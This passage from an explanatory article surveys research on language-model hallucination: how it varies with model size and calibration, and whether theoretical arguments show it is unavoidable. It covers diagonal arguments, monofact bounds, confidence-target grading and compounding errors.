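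Haiku also hallucinated less than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rate was 4.1%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, since the two models belong to different releases and Sonnet refused 19% of prompts while Haiku refused 1%. Churilov has no explanation for the difference.

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, September 2026) looks at size more directly. This benchmark gave 17 open models 270 programming requests, nearly all of which were impossible to satisfy with correct code. Some requests asked for things that mathematics or logic rules out, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. On these, the share of hallucinated responses fell from 84% for models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32% for those with at least 80 billion. Other requests named plausible packages or features that don't exist, and on those the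 share fell only from 88% to 61%.

These groups differ in age as well as size. The four smallest models date from 2023 or 2024, and the five largest from 2025 or 2026. Comparisons within families give conflicting results. Qwen2.5-Coder hallucinated in 69% of requests at 7B and 37% at 32B, while OpenAI's open models gpt-oss 20B and 120B tied at 46%. Dasu and colleagues consider the gpt-oss pair the cleanest comparison because the two models share a training recipe. But both use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The larger model has almost six times as many parameters in total but uses only 1.4 times as many per token (5.1 billion versus 3.6 billion), so the tie may be weak evidence about scale in the usual sense.

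Size may help less with package names because a model can't work out from general principles whether someone has published a package under a given name. Hallucination rates also varied with the wording of the request, from 64% when it presented the task as internal documentation to 43% when it came from someone learning the language. Models usually spotted visible flaws, accepting misspelled names of real packages on only 14% of prompts, but they accepted correctly spelled names of fictional JavaScript packages on 94%.

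### Objects in images

Models that describe images can name things that aren't there. CHAIR, a measure from 2018, compares the objects in a caption with a list of the objects in the picture. It gives the share of named objects that are absent, or the share of sentences that name at least one absent object. POPE, from 2023, uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image contains a dog. Half the questions are about absent objects, and the hardest of these are about objects that often appear alongside those in the picture.

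Size can affect these scores in ways that have little to do with accuracy. A larger model that mentions more objects per sentence has more chances to include a wrong one, so its per-sentence rate can rise even as its per-object rate falls. Many image models also join a separate vision component to a language model, and a developer can enlarge the language model without improving the visual information it receives.

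### Calibration

A larger model could also hallucinate less by recognizing when it is likely to be wrong. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that larger models were better calibrated and better at judging which questions they could answer. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that on US medical exam questions where GPT-4 gave its chosen answers an average probability of 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar level of confidence. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but the two models differ in more than size.

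Newer work on base models finds that calibration depends less on size. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measures a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer, counting different wordings of the same answer together. By this measure, even base models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered without a chain of thought. This needn't contradict Kadavath and colleagues, who used different measures. A small model that knows very little can still be well calibrated if its confidence is low.

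Post-training can undo this. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three versions of one 7B model, Mistral. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, which also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly worse. The first two kinds of training penalize a model for assigning the wrong probabilities to text, and preference training does not. This supports Raza Habib's April 2024 diagnosis that training on human preferences worsens calibration, but not Habib's one-year forecast based on it.

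After post-training, larger models aren't reliably better calibrated. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports the average gap between confidence and accuracy on TruthfulQA for chat models of several sizes. For Qwen2.5, the gap was 30 percentage points at 7B, 47 at 14B, 31 at 32B and 46 at 72B. For Llama 3, it was 38 points at 8B and 42 at 70B. TruthfulQA is a hard test of calibration because its questions target misconceptions that models may repeat with high confidence. The paper's correction method reduced the gap for all six models, to as little as 5 points for Qwen2.5-32B, which shows that much of the miscalibration can be fixed without a larger model.

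Confidence is also less useful for detecting unsupported claims once a model has already made one. In July 2026 Chakrabarti tested semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers repeatedly, on four Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B parameters. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run, so the models appeared more confident in the later claims. The drop was about as large in the 8B model as in the smaller ones.

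## Is some hallucination unavoidable?

A model that must answer every question will sometimes be wrong, but none of the four best-known arguments that hallucination is unavoidable shows that a model free to abstain must hallucinate on ordinary questions. One argument comes from computability theory, two come from statistics, and one is based on how models write one token at a time. The statistical arguments give a minimum rate, but only for models that stay calibrated to their training text, as base models tend to.

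### No model can match every possible truth

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a computer program that returns an output for every possible input. They assume that each input *s* has exactly one correct output, *f*(*s*), and that some program could compute *f*. The model learns from examples of inputs paired with correct outputs. They define the model as hallucinating if, at every stage of training, its output differs from *f*(*s*) on at least one input.

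The proof adapts the diagonal argument that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. All models whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the input, which includes every current one, can be listed, at every stage of their training, as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. Every possible input can also be listed, as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. The proof then defines the correct answer to each input, *f*(*s*), so that *f*(*s*₀) differs from what *h*₀ outputs on *s*₀, *f*(*s*₁) differs from what *h*₁ outputs on *s*₁, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one input wrong.

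A small change makes each model wrong on infinitely many inputs. If *f*(*s*ᵢ) differs from the outputs of all models from *h*₀ to *h*ᵢ, then each model is wrong on its own input and on every later one. The list can also consist of a single model at different stages of training, so for any computable model there is some truth it never fully learns.

But the proof takes the models as given and then constructs a ground truth that they get wrong. It doesn't show that any model gets a particular real question wrong, and it gives no hallucination rate. Xu and colleagues also give some more natural examples, such as listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. A model that runs in polynomial time can't do this because there are 2ⁿ strings, and adding layers or training data doesn't change that. They acknowledge that their account doesn't cover hallucination on problems a model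 can compute, which include nearly all the questions in factual benchmarks.

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but deny that it explains the practical problem. An infinite set of inputs can still be extremely rare. If a model erred only on prompts longer than a billion characters, it would err on infinitely many prompts, but no user would notice. The same reply works against a 2024 proof by Banerjee and colleagues, which also relies on a diagonal argument and starts from the halting problem (no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever finish).

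The definition also counts "I don't know" as an error unless it is the one correct output. Xu and colleagues note that a model may decline any number of questions, but they argue that once it answers one from outside its training data, it hallucinates under some possible truth. This claim is weak because almost any answer would be wrong under some imaginable truth. They also accept that the theorem doesn't apply to a model with a search engine or database, which gives it another source of information about *f*.

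### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived a minimum hallucination rate for what they call arbitrary facts, those that no rule predicts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. They assume ideal training data, with *n* independently drawn documents that each contain at most one such fact and no false ones. The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by *n*.

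This rate matters because of a result that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of observations so far that are the only one of their kind is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 are each the only one of their species on the list, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species.

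A calibrated model has to reproduce this pattern. Calibration here means that the statements a model generates with a given probability appear in real text with the same probability, on average. If 20% of the facts in new text are ones that the training data lacked, a calibrated model will also produce unseen statements about 20% of the time. It can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of those it produces are false. For at least 99% of training sets, Kalai and Vempala show that

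hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*

The bound also requires that, on average, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

If a corpus has 100 million statements of someone's birthday, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, the monofact rate is 20%. A calibrated base model should then get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. But the formula does not guarantee any minimum error rate here, because its third term, a correction, is larger than the monofact rate. Each person has 364 wrong dates for one right date, so that term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points.

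In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proved a version that covers prompts and abstention and handles this case much better. For birthdays, with *N* training examples and miscalibration δ, it becomes

error rate ≥ share of one-offs − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the minimum is 18.0%. With one million, it is 7.7%, although the share of one-offs is still 20%. These rates assume that users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them, so a test of obscure people could produce a much higher rate. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can reduce its error rate to about the share of one-offs, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum.

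Several kinds of fact escape the bound:

- **Facts that the training text repeats**, such as the capitals of countries.
- **Facts that follow from rules**, such as which of two numbers is larger.
- **Facts in a document that the model has in front of it.** A system could check its summary against the source and filter out mistakes.

References to published work should mostly escape it too, since a paper usually appears on its authors' web pages, in indexes and in other papers. Yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause, and a larger model could reduce such errors. More training data does not necessarily lower the monofact rate, because in many natural distributions a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once however large the dataset grows.

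The theory also defines a fact unusually, as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce (*Innovation*, 2026). If that source is Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia lacks counts as a hallucination. In their empirical study, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) treated the bound as an equation and found that its coefficients varied a lot with the type of model, its capacity and the data. They therefore concentrated on the qualitative relationship. This variation also makes the formula a poor way to predict a benchmark score.

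Kalai and Vempala warn that their result doesn't mean hallucination is inevitable. Post-training can make a model less calibrated, as it did with GPT-4, and the bound then weakens.

### Generating valid statements is harder than recognizing them

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the argument to errors of every kind. Its main step turns any language model into a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid ones. Let *V* be the number of valid statements and *E* the number of plausible false ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/*E*. The test set is half real text and half false statements picked at random. Then

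generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − δ

where δ is the gap between how often the model and real text produce statements above the threshold.

The classifier can accept a false statement or reject a valid one that falls below the threshold. Each false statement it accepts adds 1/(2*E*) to the misclassification rate, but the model generates that statement with a probability above 1/*E*, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate. If real text often contains statements below the threshold, a calibrated model must generate such statements about as often. Each has a probability of at most 1/*E*, so the valid ones make up at most *V*/*E* of the model's output, and the other statements it generates below the threshold must be false.

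For birthdays that the training data lacks, the classifier can do no better than chance, so its misclassification rate is about 50% and the minimum error rate for a calibrated model is close to 100%. Other errors come from a poor model rather than missing information. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". The correct continuations are "her mind" and "his mind", so the model is wrong at least half the time if both openings are equally common. More data wouldn't help, but a model that uses more of the preceding words would get both right.

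Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable "only for base models". They describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because real text doesn't consist mostly of people saying that they don't know.

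This example shows that hallucination isn't strictly inevitable, but the system isn't very useful. It is harder to determine how many right answers a model must give up to avoid wrong ones.

### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues attribute models' tendency to guess when they could abstain to right-or-wrong grading, under which a guess can only help the score. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

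"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding a confidence target *t* to each question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. Under right-or-wrong grading, the same guess has an expected score of +0.6. At exactly 75% confidence, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

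In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (the revised version in *Nature*), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on four frontier models with 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried to reduce hallucination by having a model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed.

| Mean score on SimpleQA | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
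|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scoring rule not stated | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Same, with the consistency check | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Stated penalty of 1 point | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Same, with the consistency check | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

A developer would drop the check to maximize accuracy but keep it to maximize the penalized score. But the check also raised scores when a point was deducted for each error and the penalty wasn't in the prompt. For every model, the gain was at least as large as when the penalty was in the prompt. GPT-5, for instance, went from 0.05 to 0.28 without it. So the penalty alone is enough to reward the check. The benefit of stating the penalty is that one model can adapt to several levels of risk.

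The four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

Smaller models may not follow the rule at all. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the target at 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the target from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points.

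One possible explanation is that the models can't estimate how likely they are to be right. Moon tested this by giving them the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. They still averaged only 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly.

Larger models have some of the ability needed to abstain when unsure. Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that GPT-4o's confidence predicted when it would abstain about ten times as strongly as other factors, such as question difficulty. But according to Moon's summary of the same work, GPT-4o applied stated targets badly, abstaining on 47% of questions when the target was only 10%. Moon also reports that Zong and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found that models were far more sensitive to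 a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors.

A developer could instead apply the target outside the model, by withholding any answer whose estimated probability of being right is too low. In Moon's tests, this method beat the "I abstain" instruction at a 50% target when the estimates were tuned on the same questions. When the estimates were tuned on a different set of trivia questions, it did worse than the instruction at a 75% target.

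Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence target, and that "right, wrong or abstained" is a crude way to grade a hedged answer. Their incentive argument explains why a developer might tolerate guessing, but it doesn't measure how much hallucination the benchmarks cause. Google's models became much more willing to abstain within about a year, while most popular benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

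### Errors that compound

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that models that write one token at a time can't be made reliable over long answers. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer is almost never correct. Scrapbox's *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces posts in which LeCun says that training can reduce *e* but can't eliminate the problem.

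Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra of the error-compounding argument is correct, but it may not describe real systems. The argument assumes that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from one. LeCun's slides, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, state the independence assumption openly. LeCun also called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

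Chakrabarti found that one unsupported claim makes the next more likely, so errors are not independent. As an extreme case, suppose 1% of tokens are errors, but they all fall in one answer out of ten. Nine answers in ten are then correct, whatever the formula predicts, and the rest have an error rate above the 1% average.

The second assumption matters more. Suppose that at each token, a model that is on track goes wrong with probability *e*, and a model that has gone wrong recovers with probability *r*. Over a long answer, the chance of being on track settles at *r*/(*e* + *r*) instead of falling to zero. With *e* at 1% and *r* at 10%, it is about 91%. Recovery helps most when a model reasons before it answers, because it can correct a mistake before the user sees it. It helps less in a biography, where a false sentence remains in the answer even if the model recovers afterward.

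Some evidence supports both benefits. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK when it answered directly, but Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably counts letters by spelling the word out first. The longer output is more accurate, while LeCun's formula predicts the opposite if *e* is the same for both. When Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust the text between two unsupported claims, 21% to 60% of the second claims no longer occurred.

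Writing one token at a time does not force *e* above zero either. Kalai and Vempala note that any probability distribution over whole documents, including one that contains no errors, can be rewritten as a series of next-token probabilities. They allow that limits on computation could still make token-by-token writing cause errors in practice.

Theorists have also studied whether a program that keeps generating text must keep making errors. In a setup that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024, an opponent secretly picks a language (an infinite set of valid strings) from a known collection. The opponent reveals one valid string at each step, and the program must respond with a valid string that the opponent hasn't yet shown. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that if the collection is countable (its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), some program eventually stops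 making errors. Unlike the language model in Xu and colleagues' proof, this program can choose what to say.

In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied larger, uncountable collections of languages. For any error rate above zero, up to 100%, they constructed a collection for which that is the lowest rate a program can achieve in the long run. For another collection, an opponent can prevent any given program from ever producing a valid string. The minimum rate therefore depends on which collection the program has to learn. The languages that computer programs can define are countable, so these results don't imply a minimum hallucination rate for real models.
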